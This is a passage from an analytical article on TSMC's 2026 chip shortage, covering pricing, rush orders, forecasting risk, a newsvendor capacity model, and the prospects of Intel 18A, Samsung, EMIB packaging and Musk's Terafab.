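At the 10% that JPMorgan reported, other customers would wait about five days longer, which is inconvenient but hardly a shortage. The delay grows quickly as more customers pay to rush. If every batch were a hot run, every batch would take three months again and customers would have paid extra for nothing. TSMC can therefore sell only a limited number of hot runs before they lose their value, which helps explain the high price.

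Paying for hot runs gives the buyer a one-time gain. Suppose a company receives 1,000 wafers a month and has 3,000 in the fab. If hot runs move its wafers twice as fast, it will need only 1,500 in the fab and will receive the other 1,500 early. After that it will get 1,000 a month, as before. This could be very useful for a product launch, but the company would need a larger allocation to keep increasing its sales.

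Hot runs can reduce total supply. Zuhair points out that constant rushing makes a production line less efficient and mistakes more likely. For example, a fab might keep a machine idle so that it is free when a rushed batch arrives. If such disruption cut the line's output by 2%, or 2,000 wafers a month, the average cycle would lengthen to 3.06 months with the same amount of work in progress.

### Why TSMC didn't charge what the market would bear

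TSMC's price increases were much too small to eliminate the orders it couldn't fill. Huang told investors in January that pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic". The memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were less restrained, raising their prices by 65% to 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Culpan.

On TSMC's July earnings call, Hariharan said he thought a leading foundry should be more profitable than a memory maker in the long run, because it has fewer competitors. C.C. Wei agreed that a higher margin was better, but said TSMC was a partner to its customers and didn't want to force them out of the market. He said they couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise. He joked that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin and would be happy with 68%, just above the 67.7% TSMC had just reported.

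In his answer, Wei explained why TSMC didn't multiply its prices by four or five, which nobody on the call had suggested, but not why it settled for increases of 5% or 10% when it might have got 30%.

TSMC probably raises prices less sharply than memory makers do in a shortage partly because its customers commit to a manufacturer long before they buy. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so buyers can switch when prices change. Memory makers charge what they can in a shortage because prices collapse in a glut. TSMC's customers can't switch a finished design so easily, but one that had paid 30% more because it couldn't leave would have a strong reason to take its next design to Intel or Samsung. TSMC might then miss those orders in a later slump, when it needed them to keep its fabs full.

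Much higher prices would also have changed who got the wafers without producing many more of them before 2028. In the earlier illustration, a wafer gives either 22 accelerators or about 610 phone chips. If the wafer costs $20,000, doubling its price adds about $900 to each accelerator and $33 to each phone chip. Nvidia can absorb $900 on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but $33 is a lot for a phone maker. TSMC would have ended up even more dependent on a few AI companies. (This may worry outsiders more than it worries Wei, who said in July that the growing weight of TSMC's largest customers was "not our concern".)

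In June 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly promised to support TSMC in raising its prices for wafers and CoWoS packaging, according to Nomad76 in *TSMC Thinking to Raise Prices, NVIDIA's Jensen Fully Supports the Idea*. Nvidia had less to fear from higher prices than most of TSMC's other customers.

Culpan's reporting suggests that TSMC's pricing is more opportunistic than the company says. Several sources told him that senior managers had seen memory makers charge more and had therefore been pressing sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to do the same. The managers told staff to justify the increases by citing the value of TSMC's technology. Wei told shareholders in June that he "would like to" raise prices. When Culpan asked about the increases, TSMC said it doesn't comment on pricing and repeated that its strategy was "strategic, not opportunistic".

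The N7 price increase is especially hard to attribute to the AI shortage. Sohail had described some N7 lines as idle in 2025, and TSMC planned to use them for steps in making N3 wafers. Rising costs could explain the increase, as could the difficulty of moving an N7 design elsewhere.

TSMC reportedly asked for fairly small increases on orders planned in advance, 10% to 15% more for additional HPC capacity in 2027, and up to double the usual price for rush orders (hot runs). This way it could earn something from the shortage without making every customer's costs unpredictable. The hot-run premium was probably the closest thing to a market price for scarce N3 capacity, but customers were paying for a place in the queue and might not have paid as much for all their wafers.

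TSMC could also ration capacity by means other than price. In November, TechSpot relayed a Chinese report that TSMC was setting a credit limit for each customer, based partly on the customer's balance sheet, and asking for cash for any part of an order above the limit. If the report is right, a young AI company with large orders and little money could find it harder to get wafers than an established one, even at the same price.

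## The dispute over whether TSMC was building too little or too much

Higher prices and rationing only divided up the wafers TSMC could already make. Making more required new fabs, and in early 2026 people disagreed about whether TSMC was building too many or too few. Some investors feared that an AI bubble would burst around the time the fabs opened. Ben Thompson of Stratechery thought TSMC was building so cautiously that its customers would lose a great deal of revenue.

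### The fear of a bubble

In a bubble, cloud providers and AI companies would be buying far more computing power than their users would ever pay for. Once they realised this, they would cut their orders, and TSMC would be left paying for fabs it had built to meet demand at the end of the decade.

On TSMC's January earnings call, JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan told C.C. Wei that financial markets were worried about a bubble and that the chip industry's upswing had probably lasted a little longer than usual. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei replied. He said that if TSMC didn't invest its $52 billion to $56 billion carefully, it would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

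If TSMC depreciated $54 billion of capital spending evenly over five years, the charge would be $10.8 billion a year. With 2026 revenue of about $159 billion, TSMC would lose only about seven percentage points of gross margin to that charge, even if everything it bought with the money stood idle. It would still be very profitable. But this rough calculation understates the risk, because a slump that emptied every new fab would also leave older ones underused and push prices down, and TSMC expected to keep spending heavily in 2027 and 2028.

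The last slump left some of TSMC's most advanced lines with unused capacity. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC's Heroic Assumption* put utilisation in the second quarter of 2023 at about 75% for N16, an older node, and about 88% for N5.

The technology analyst Ben Bajarin (2026), in *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, puts the cost of a new fab at roughly $30 billion and writes that fabs lose money when utilisation falls below 75% to 80%. That can't be true of TSMC as a whole, which used only 71% to 75% of its capacity in 2023 and still earned a gross margin of 54%. The claim is more plausible for a new fab whose owner is still depreciating the machines.

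### How Wei checked the demand

Wei told Hariharan that he had spent the previous three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and all the cloud providers. The cloud providers showed him evidence that AI was improving their business and financial returns. One said AI had helped its social media services keep adding users. Wei also checked the cloud providers' finances and found that the companies were "very rich" and in better financial shape than TSMC.

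By July TSMC was also checking that data centres were ready to use its chips. This was sensible, because stockpiles had helped turn the pandemic shortage into the slump of 2023.

These checks were better evidence of demand in 2026 than in 2029. A rich cloud provider can pay for its chips, but it can also stop ordering them at any time. A finished data centre shows that its owner will use this year's chips, but the owner may not want another data centre. The people Wei questioned also wanted him to build more, so they had good reason to show him their most successful products, and he didn't publish what they showed him.

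Wei said "I do not know" when discussing whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, although AI demand looked "endless" to him. On TSMC's July call, he said he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way. Even a brief dip would hurt TSMC because its fixed costs are so high.

Some investors found the checks reassuring. *TSMC's Green Signal*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argued that whatever TSMC had seen must have been encouraging enough for it to raise its spending. This reasoning risks being circular, because TSMC was relying partly on the confidence of cloud providers, and investors were relying on the confidence of TSMC. If the cloud providers were wrong about AI, TSMC and those investors would be wrong too.

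In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said that some of TSMC's direct customers were financing or investing in AI demand themselves. If a chip designer invests in an AI company that spends the money on the designer's chips, the order is better evidence of the designer's confidence than of what users will pay. Wei said TSMC had made no such financial arrangements. That protects TSMC from losses on the investments, but it may still be building fabs to fill the resulting orders.

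### Why honest forecasts add up to too much

Wei said in July that his customers' truths added up to "not a truth", which can happen when customers are competing for the same business. Suppose three chip designers are competing to supply 10 million accelerators. One expects to win 70% of the business, another 40% and the third 20%. Together they would ask TSMC to make 13 million, even though none of them is lying or being especially unreasonable.

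TSMC could also count the same chip twice. If a cloud provider asks TSMC directly for more chips and Nvidia asks for the wafers to supply that provider, both requests may refer to the same accelerators.

Scarcity gives customers a reason to request more than they need. Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers and two customers need 80 each. If the foundry divides the wafers in proportion to the requests, each customer gets 50. A customer that asks for 160 while the other asks for 80 gets 67, and the other gets 33. Both therefore learn to ask for 160. Each gets 50 again, but the foundry now sees requests for 320 wafers when its customers need only 160. Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming.

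If the foundry believes the requests and expands to 320 wafers, half the capacity will stand idle, because customers will stop exaggerating as soon as they can get what they need. Orders would collapse even though customers' real needs hadn't changed.

Published estimates of TSMC's shortage vary widely enough that customers may be inflating their requests. In November 2025 Wei said advanced capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use. Two months later Bajarin estimated the shortfall at 20% to 25% of the wafers customers would take if supply were unlimited, which puts demand about 25% to 33% above supply. He acknowledged that this might be conservative. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank told Wei in July that analysts assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but said the gap was very big.

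These estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since Wei was describing plans for future products. Still, a foundry would need to be far more confident about demand to build for three times its current output than for 1.3 times.

TSMC has some protection against customers exaggerating their requests. It doesn't have to divide wafers in proportion to those requests, and its long preparation with customers gives it a good idea of which products they are developing and when. Wei conceded that his judgement of the total "might not be correct".

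### Thompson's argument

Thompson thought the greater danger was that TSMC would build too little. He published his case in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* less than two weeks after TSMC announced its January budget.

He begins with what the largest technology companies had told investors the previous quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. Microsoft and Google also reported more demand than they could meet. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said his company kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding that it needed more.

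Thompson then cites Wei's remarks about the silicon bottleneck and blames the shortage on TSMC's flat capital spending in 2023 and 2024, which he takes as a sign that the company "didn't buy the hype" after ChatGPT appeared. He thinks the technology companies had already lost a lot of revenue as a result.

He expected the problem to continue, because TSMC planned to raise its spending by a smaller percentage in 2026 than in 2025, and cloud providers were increasing theirs faster.

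Thompson calls TSMC's behaviour "extremely rational", because most of a foundry's costs are fixed and overbuilding could weaken its prices for years. But he argues that by building cautiously, TSMC passes the risk to its customers. It is less likely to end up paying for idle fabs, but a chip shortage becomes more likely, and in a shortage cloud providers lose the sales they could have made with the missing chips.

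The customers' loss is harder to see, because no company reports the revenue it would have earned with more chips. The loss will not bankrupt any of them, but Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade, surely more than it would cost to turn Intel or Samsung into a serious competitor.

Thompson concludes that it is useless for customers to plead with TSMC, because they would be asking it to take on a risk it has already declined. He argues that TSMC would invest more only if it feared losing business to another foundry, whose own fabs would also add to the supply. He presents such competition as the only way to get a true AI bubble, "with all of the potential benefits that entails", or to meet demand in 2028 if the demand is real.

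### Objections to Thompson

The remarks from technology executives are weaker evidence than they look. Executives spending enormous sums on data centres have a reason to tell investors that customers are waiting. None of the executives Thompson quotes blames TSMC for the shortage, and Google's finance chief talked about the pace of server deployment and data-centre construction. Some of the revenue may have been delayed rather than lost, since a customer that can't rent computing power this quarter may rent it in the next.

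Comparing the growth of cloud providers' capital spending with TSMC's is also a little misleading. Cloud providers spend on land, buildings, power equipment and memory as well as on TSMC's chips, and Amazon's total includes spending on its retail business. Their budgets can rise quickly without TSMC needing to increase wafer output at the same rate.

Thompson also has the benefit of hindsight. According to Chiam and colleagues, analysts' forecasts of Google's 2026 capital spending had roughly doubled by March of that year. If analysts who followed Google closely could be so wrong about a single year, TSMC had little chance of making an accurate forecast in 2023, when a quarter or more of its capacity was idle. This excuses some of TSMC's caution, though it also suggests the company should have allowed for much higher demand than it expected.

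In Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026), the journalist Tim Culpan calls the accusation that TSMC alone is slowing down AI "untrue and unfair", though he does not name Thompson. He points out that TSMC depends on others for land, utilities and equipment, and that the same critics had said nothing about memory makers, whose chips were also scarce.

Culpan reports that TSMC's wafer shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were 28.1% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth in six years. The figure covers all nodes, so it doesn't show how much the supply of AI chips grew. He also notes that closing old fabs to make room for advanced production meant giving up easy income, because TSMC had already written off most of their cost.

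### A newsvendor's calculation

Part of the disagreement is about whose losses count. A standard problem in operations research makes this clearer. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses money on each unsold paper and misses a profit whenever a customer wants a paper and none are left.

A foundry choosing its capacity has a similar problem. Let Cu be the loss on each unit of demand it can't meet, and Co the loss on each unit of capacity that stands idle. The newsvendor rule is to build until

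chance of meeting all demand = Cu / (Cu + Co)

The rule comes from weighing the expected cost of one more unit of capacity against its expected benefit. If the existing capacity is enough, which has probability P, the extra unit stands idle and costs the owner Co. If a customer needs the extra unit, which has probability 1 − P, the owner avoids a loss of Cu. The unit is worth adding as long as (1 − P) × Cu is more than P × Co. The two are equal when P is Cu / (Cu + Co).

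As a hypothetical example, if a missing unit of capacity and an idle one each cost TSMC $1, it should aim for a 50% chance of meeting all demand. A customer that loses $4 for each missing unit, and would lose $1 for each idle one if it owned the fab, would choose a chance of 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

Suppose also that demand in 2028 is equally likely to be anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. TSMC would build capacity for 150,000, and the customer would want it to build capacity for 180,000.

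| | Capacity of 150,000 | Capacity of 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting all demand | 50% | 80% |
| Missing wafers, on average | 12,500 | 2,000 |
| Idle wafers, on average | 12,500 | 32,000 |
| TSMC's average loss | 25,000 | 34,000 |
| Customers' average loss | 50,000 | 8,000 |

The extra capacity would cost TSMC 9,000 and save its customers 42,000. If TSMC had to bear the whole cost, it would be right to refuse, as Thompson argues, even though TSMC and its customers combined would be better off with the larger fabs.

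A customer that hasn't promised to buy anything loses nothing when TSMC's fab is idle, so its Co is zero and the formula gives 100%. It would like TSMC to have enough capacity for any demand, however unlikely, which is another reason for TSMC to be suspicious of customers' requests.

Assuming that TSMC's two losses are equal may exaggerate its caution. In the earlier example of a $10 billion fab, each wafer earned a gross profit of $12,000 and each idle unit of capacity cost $5,000 in depreciation, so TSMC should aim for 12,000 / 17,000, or 71%. But TSMC may lose less than $12,000 on a missing wafer, because customers with nowhere else to go will often wait, and more than $5,000 on an idle unit, because spare capacity lets customers bargain for lower prices on every wafer. The right target depends heavily on these two losses, which outsiders can't measure.

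### Could customers share the risk?

Thompson says that only competition will truly motivate TSMC to take more risk. The example suggests another solution, in which customers pay for some of the idle capacity. If they covered three-quarters of TSMC's loss on each idle unit, its Co would fall from 1 to 0.25. TSMC would then aim for 1 / 1.25, or 80%, the same as the customer. Its average loss would fall from 25,000 to 10,000, and the customers' average loss would fall from 50,000 to 32,000, including their payments for idle wafers.

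TSMC began accepting prepayments in the third quarter of 2021 to fund increases in capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Throws Down a $40B-$44B Gauntlet*. It still held about $9 billion of them at the end of 2023, less than a third of what Bajarin estimated a single fab would cost. Bajarin calculated that TSMC could use three or four more fabs just to meet demand in early 2026, which by his estimate would cost $90 billion to $120 billion.

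Prepayments alone wouldn't solve the problem, however, because TSMC already had plenty of cash and customers eventually get the value of their prepayments back. To take on some of the risk, customers would have to let TSMC keep the money if they didn't buy the wafers, or promise to buy a minimum amount whether or not they needed it.

Such a promise would have to last a long time. A supply agreement of three to four years, the length Broadcom's Natarajan Ramachandran described in March, could expire before a fab begun at the same time reached full output. An agreement of that length would mostly help a customer get wafers from fabs TSMC was already building.

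AI companies are wary of long commitments for the same reason as TSMC. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, recalled on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been very conservative about buying computing power in case revenue grew more slowly than he hoped. Revenue then grew faster than expected. Dylan Patel thought Anthropic needed well over five gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2026 and would find it very hard to get. Anthropic's caution therefore contributed to the shortage, as TSMC's did. A company that wouldn't commit to renting enough computers for the following year was unlikely to guarantee demand for a fab at the end of the decade.

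### Would competition make TSMC build more?

In newsvendor terms, Thompson's claim is that a strong rival would raise Cu, TSMC's cost of building too little. A customer that can't get a wafer today usually waits for one, but if it could go to another foundry, TSMC might lose its orders for years. If the cost of building too much stayed at 1, raising Cu from 1 to 4 would raise TSMC's target chance of having enough capacity from 50% to 80%.

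But competition could also make idle capacity more expensive. Culpan notes that if the industry had more capacity, customers would have more power over foundries in a slowdown. If this raised Co from 1 to 2, TSMC's target would be 4 / 6, or 67%. TSMC would also expect fewer orders, because its rival would take some. Total supply would probably still rise, but by less than Thompson suggests when he adds the rival's fabs to those of a larger TSMC. The memory industry had three big competitors and still ran short in 2026, so competition doesn't guarantee enough chips.

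Wei has given conflicting answers about whether rivals affect his plans. In April he said TSMC prepared capacity to meet customers' demand, "not because of our competitor". In July, when Hariharan asked whether competitive pressure influenced the expansion, Wei said TSMC always considered the competition and called it "number one". He spent most of that answer on customers' forecasts, so he may have meant only that competition was the first item on a list.

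In the same month, TSMC raised the midpoint of its 2026 budget to 52% above its 2025 spending. Wei attributed this mainly to rising demand and pressure from customers, and partly to higher equipment prices. If he is right, customers' requests persuaded TSMC to take more risk, which Thompson had thought they couldn't do. But Intel and Samsung were also trying to win TSMC's customers by then, so competition may have been a motive.

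Thompson was still unimpressed in April, when TSMC said only that it would spend near the top of its original range. He thought the company's leaders were "not truly bought into the AI growth story", according to a summary in Stratechery's *TSMC* archive.

Thompson's solution also depends on chip buyers that have good reasons not to try it. He accepts that moving a chip to Intel or Samsung takes years and could leave the customer with a worse product. Every large chip buyer would benefit from a second strong foundry, but each would benefit almost as much if another company took the risk of being the foundry's first big customer.

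## Chip designers look to Intel and Samsung

In November 2026 Intel announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced manufacturing process. Intel has mostly made chips for its own products, but it had spent five years trying to compete with TSMC as a foundry. Samsung, the only other company with a comparable process, already had a large order from Tesla. But a chip designed for one foundry needs a largely new physical design at another, so neither rival could relieve much of the shortage in 2026.

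### What people said in January

TSMC's refusals gave Intel and Samsung an opening. Van Gerven (2026) argued in *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* that Nvidia, Broadcom and other large customers would have to look elsewhere, which might help the two companies win back some of the market for advanced chips. In early February, his magazine, Bits&Chips, carried a report that Apple and Nvidia were considering moving part of their production to Intel.

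Intel also had political support. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025, and in September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. On TSMC's January call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said the US president seemed pleased with Intel's progress and had mentioned Nvidia and Apple as possible partners. Chan asked whether TSMC should worry about losing them. Wei said no, because "it's not money to help you to compete". He added that he would like the same investors to put money into TSMC.

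Nvidia's investment in Intel didn't include an order for wafers. The two companies agreed to develop processors for PCs and data centres together, but Nvidia didn't promise to have Intel make its GPUs.

### Orders, tests and rumours

A designer evaluating a process studies the foundry's documents and simulates its own circuits. It may then pay for a test chip to see whether real silicon matches the simulations. Neither step obliges it to buy anything, so a company short of wafers has good reason to evaluate other foundries.

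Tesla has gone furthest in turning to another manufacturer. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a contract worth 22.8 trillion won (about $16.5 billion) that runs to the end of 2033. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it was for Tesla's AI6 chip, which Samsung would make at its new fab in Taylor, Texas. When JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan asked in April 2026 how TSMC would win Tesla back, Wei replied that Tesla was still a customer.

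The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported in November 2025 that Apple had signed a confidentiality agreement with Intel and was working with an early design kit for 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. He thought Intel could be shipping Apple's cheapest Mac processors by mid-2027. A year later neither company had confirmed a deal, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026).

Reuters reported in March 2025 that Nvidia and Broadcom were testing Intel's 18A process, and in December that Nvidia had stopped. An earlier round of tests in 2024 had disappointed Broadcom. AMD was evaluating 18A in March 2025 and held early talks with Intel that autumn, according to press reports. Google was linked mainly to Intel's packaging, which TrendForce reported in late 2025 that Google planned to use for a TPU due in 2027.

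| Company | Process or service | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Samsung, reportedly 2 nm | Contract disclosed in July 2025 | Signed order |
| Unnamed company | Intel 18A-P | Intel's announcement in November 2026 | Signed order |
| Nvidia | Intel 18A | Tests in 2025, reportedly stopped | Test chip |
| Broadcom | Intel 18A | Tests reported in 2024 and 2025 | Test chip |
| Apple | Intel 18A-P | Reported work with a design kit; no confirmed deal | Evaluation |
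| AMD | Intel 18A | Evaluation and early talks reported in 2025 | Evaluation |
| Google | Intel packaging | Reported plan for a 2027 TPU | Rumour |

Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, announced the unnamed customer at a conference in Texas on 18 November. "We just signed the first customer," he said, according to Rojas (2026) in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. Intel gave no contract value. Park (2026) points out in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보*, a report for the Korean site iNews24, that nobody can estimate the revenue without a production date or volume.

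Bajarin speculated that the customer was Nvidia, Apple or a large cloud provider. He said Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their central processors, according to ifeng's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑* (2026). It would make sense for a company to begin with a central processor rather than a huge accelerator.

It is unclear what Tan meant by "first". Intel said in February 2024 that Microsoft had chosen 18A for a chip, and later that year that Amazon would use the process too. In August 2026 the Japanese chip designer Socionext said it would develop chips on 18A-P. Stan notes that Intel didn't explain how the new customer differed from Socionext. Tan may have been counting only contracts for large-scale production. If so, none of the companies in the table had signed one for 18A before autumn 2026, although one of them could be the unnamed customer.

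### How 18A and Samsung's process work

TSMC's N2 process uses nanosheet transistors, also known as gate-all-around transistors, which Samsung and Intel now make too. Samsung was first, with its 3 nm process in 2022, and Intel introduced its version, RibbonFET, with 18A. A customer leaving TSMC for either rival would therefore get a similar kind of transistor, though not necessarily one as fast or as easy to manufacture.

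The more unusual feature of 18A is backside power delivery. In an ordinary chip, the transistors sit on the silicon and all the wiring lies above them. Electricity enters at the top and passes down through more than a dozen layers of wiring, which also hold the wires that carry data. The wires get thinner on the way down, and thin wires have high resistance, so some of the voltage is lost.

The loss matters most in chips that use a lot of power. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs a current of 1,250 amperes. If the power wiring has a resistance of only 40 millionths of an ohm, then:

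voltage lost = 1,250 × 0.00004 = 0.05 volts

That is about 6% of the supply, and the wiring turns roughly 62 watts into heat. Halving the resistance would halve both losses.

Intel reduces the resistance by moving the power wires to the other side of the wafer. The fab first builds the transistors and the data wiring as usual. It then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer for support, grinds away nearly all the original silicon, and makes thick power wires on the exposed back. This leaves more room for data wires on the front. Intel reported in 2023 that the technique had let a test chip run about 6% faster.

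Backside power also has disadvantages. Bonding and grinding add steps that can go wrong. The process also removes the thick silicon that normally spreads heat away from the transistors, which makes cooling harder, especially in an accelerator.

Intel was selling PC processors with backside power by January 2026. TSMC left it out of N2 but planned to start volume production of A16, which has it, in the second half of 2026. Samsung's first 2 nm chips also lacked it, and the company planned to add it in a 2027 version. Intel therefore led in one feature that AI chip designers wanted, but probably not for long.

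### Yield and capacity

*Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) gave 70% as the yield of 18A in November. *Intel Shares Rise 5.38% After 18A-P Customer, Microsoft EMIB Plans* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the same figure for 18A-P, so one of the articles may name the wrong process.

In either case, a yield means little without the size of the die. Intel assembles its first 18A products from fairly small dies. Suppose the 70% applies to a die of 100 square millimetres. If defects are scattered at random, a die of 800 square millimetres is good only when eight such areas in a row have no defect:

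0.7⁸ = 0.058, or about 6%

Only about four of the 64 large dies on a wafer would then work, compared with about 45 in the earlier TSMC illustration. In practice, a designer would do better by switching off faulty parts or splitting the chip into smaller dies. Still, a process with a good 70% yield on laptop processors could have far too low a yield on large accelerators. This is another reason to expect the first chips made for outside customers on 18A to be small.

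Korean press reports in late 2025 put the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process at roughly 50% to 60%, when its main product on the process was a phone processor. The yield would probably be lower for large AI chips, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

Neither company has enough capacity to replace TSMC. James (2026) writes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Outside customers must also share the 18A lines with Intel's own processors. In November, Microsoft signed a long-term agreement to buy Intel's Xeon server processors, which will add to the competition for those lines.

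Deutsche Bank's analysts think Samsung and Intel also add capacity slowly. They wrote in October that neither could bring a fab up to full production even half as fast as TSMC, according to JRJ's *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026), a Chinese summary of their note. The bank recommended buying TSMC's shares, but its claim is consistent with how few outside customers both rivals had.

### The uncertain future of 14A

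Customers choosing a foundry also consider what the foundry will offer for their next chip. Intel's next process is 14A. In July 2025, Intel warned investors that it might pause or cancel 14A if it couldn't find a large outside customer. James wrote in June 2026 that the future of 14A would depend on two deadlines, and that Intel would decide that year what to build next.

The warning was honest, but it made the problem worse. Intel wanted orders before spending the money, but customers wanted to see a working process first. A designer that moved to 18A-P might also have to return to TSMC one generation later if Intel gave up on 14A. The November contract may have helped Intel more by reassuring other customers than by adding to its sales.

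14A also poses a technical difficulty for AI chips. Intel plans to use high-NA EUV machines, a new type from ASML that prints finer features but exposes only half the usual area at a time. That reduces the largest die that can be printed in one exposure from 858 to 429 square millimetres. For anything bigger, the fab must join two exposures very precisely or the designer must split the chip. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank raised this on TSMC's July call. Wei said high-NA was a very good tool, but TSMC was waiting for it to become cheaper and more mature. In October he gave 2030 as the date for adopting it.

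### Why a design can't simply move

Engineers describe what a chip should do in code, most of which would work at any foundry. But the physical layout, which specifies the position of every transistor and wire, works only on the manufacturing process it was designed for.

Software lays out the chip using standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library for the foundry's process. The layout has to follow the foundry's design rules, which set limits such as how close two wires may be. Another foundry's cells have different sizes and speeds, so the software must place billions of transistors again, reconnect them and check that every signal still arrives on time. Moving to 18A also means redesigning the whole power network for the back of the chip.

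The blocks of an accelerator that exchange data with high-bandwidth memory and with other chips need more work by hand, because they depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors. Designers often buy these blocks from specialist companies. If no specialist has a version that works on the new process, the designer has to wait for one or develop it. Engineers try the blocks on test chips before manufacturing the full design.

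The designer then orders masks and waits several months for the first wafers. If the chip has a serious fault, the engineers correct the layout and may have to wait months again. They then qualify the chip by running samples hot and at high voltage for weeks to find the ones that would fail early. The fab can start raising output only after qualification, and the new chip's yield may be poor at first.

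Musk said in late 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would make slightly different versions of Tesla's AI5 chip, the predecessor to AI6, because the two foundries turn a design into a physical chip differently. Tesla was in effect paying for two layouts of one chip, and it wanted its software to run the same way on both.

For the largest companies, such as Nvidia, the money is a smaller obstacle than the time of their best engineers and the risk that a product arrives late. Suppose a second layout costs $500 million and each extra accelerator earns $20,000 (both figures are invented). The company would recover the cost after selling 25,000 accelerators, which would take about 1,100 wafers at the earlier rate of 22 per wafer. For a start-up that needs only 5,000 accelerators, the layout would add $100,000 to the cost of each.

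### Does it really take five years?

In January 2026, Wei said that a customer needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and design a product for it, then another one or two years to ramp up the product, for a total of three to five years. In July, he said that working with a foundry on test chips, preparing the capacity and ramping up took about five years.

The July figure is at the top of the January range, so he may have rounded up. He also included the time to prepare capacity, which a customer using an existing fab might avoid. And he had an interest in persuading customers and investors that leaving TSMC takes a long time.

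Qualcomm's experience suggests that switching manufacturers can be much quicker. In late 2021 the company launched the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor that Samsung made on its 4 nm process. About six months later, in May 2022, it launched a closely related chip, the 8+ Gen 1, made by TSMC.

The move took longer than six months, because Qualcomm must have started work on the TSMC version well before it launched the Samsung one. It also knew both foundries well. But the whole project can hardly have taken five years, since the chip used processor designs that Arm had announced only in 2021.

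Tesla's contract with Samsung fits Wei's January estimate better. Tesla signed it in July 2025, and Musk later gave mid-2028 as his target for making AI6 in volume. If nothing goes wrong, Tesla will have waited three years from signing to volume production, even though Samsung had already made its earlier chips. Microsoft's plan to use Intel's 18A process is less encouraging. Almost three years after Intel announced that plan, Tan was still describing a different contract as the first. That contract was with another customer, or perhaps was a new one with Microsoft.

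Five years is therefore believable for a company that has never used the foundry and needs it to build new capacity, but too long for an experienced customer moving to existing lines. Even three years would have been too slow to help a designer that started in January 2026, because its chips would have arrived in 2029, when TSMC also expected to have much more capacity. Companies that had begun testing in 2024 or 2025 were the most likely to benefit earlier.

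### Why Wei welcomed Intel's packaging

A designer can keep its dies at TSMC and have another company package them, which requires much less redesign. Intel's method is EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). CoWoS traditionally places all the dies on one large silicon interposer. EMIB instead embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package, only where two dies meet. The newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical connections through the bridges, which give power a more direct path to the dies.

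Small bridges use far less silicon than interposers. By the earlier formula, a wafer holds about five interposers of 5.5 reticles, or about 1,300 bridges of 50 square millimetres. If each package needed 12 bridges (an invented number), one wafer would supply about 110 packages. The actual advantage over TSMC is smaller, because newer versions of CoWoS also use bridges. Large packages can warp as they heat up, which may reduce the yield.

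Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked Wei in July how TSMC would respond to growing interest in Intel's EMIB-T packaging. Wei said he welcomed it and hoped Intel would succeed, because it would "share some of the loading from TSMC". A customer that can't package more dies has no reason to order more of them, so Intel's packaging could help TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether a customer that used Intel for packaging might later use it for wafers too. Wei answered that the businesses were separate, and that otherwise ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, would be a competitor in wafers as well. The comparison isn't very convincing, because Intel has an advanced wafer fab to offer its customers and ASE doesn't. A designer that works with Intel's engineers on a package also learns whether it can trust them to make its wafers.

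On the day Tan announced the 18A-P contract, Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use EMIB for chips it designs. Park reports that the two agreements are separate. Microsoft could therefore still have TSMC make the dies, the arrangement Wei said he wanted.

But TSMC hadn't given up on packaging. In April, when Chan asked about EMIB, Wei said "we don't leave any business on the table". In October he said TSMC was already mass-producing packages of five reticles and that he didn't think anyone else could. The shortage probably explains much of his welcome in July, since TSMC had little to lose from a competitor taking work it had no room for.

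### Musk's Terafab

Musk wanted his companies to make chips as well as buy them. His planned Texas factory, Terafab, would supply chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots and for the data centres that SpaceX, his rocket company, wants to put in space. Intel joined the project in April 2026. That month, Bloomberg reported that Musk's team had also asked Samsung for help.

Wei said in April that there were "no shortcuts" to building a fab and ramping up its production. He added that Intel and Tesla were TSMC's customers as well as its competitors.

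On TSMC's October 15 earnings call, Wei said the company was discussing with a customer whether it could use Terafab's capacity. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) describes this as the first public acknowledgement of the talks. TSMC had also sent a team to look at possible sites of its own in Texas.

The attraction for TSMC was probably speed. If Musk's companies paid for the building, TSMC might get a clean room sooner and risk less of its own money. Wei was flexible about who would own the fab but insisted that TSMC run it.

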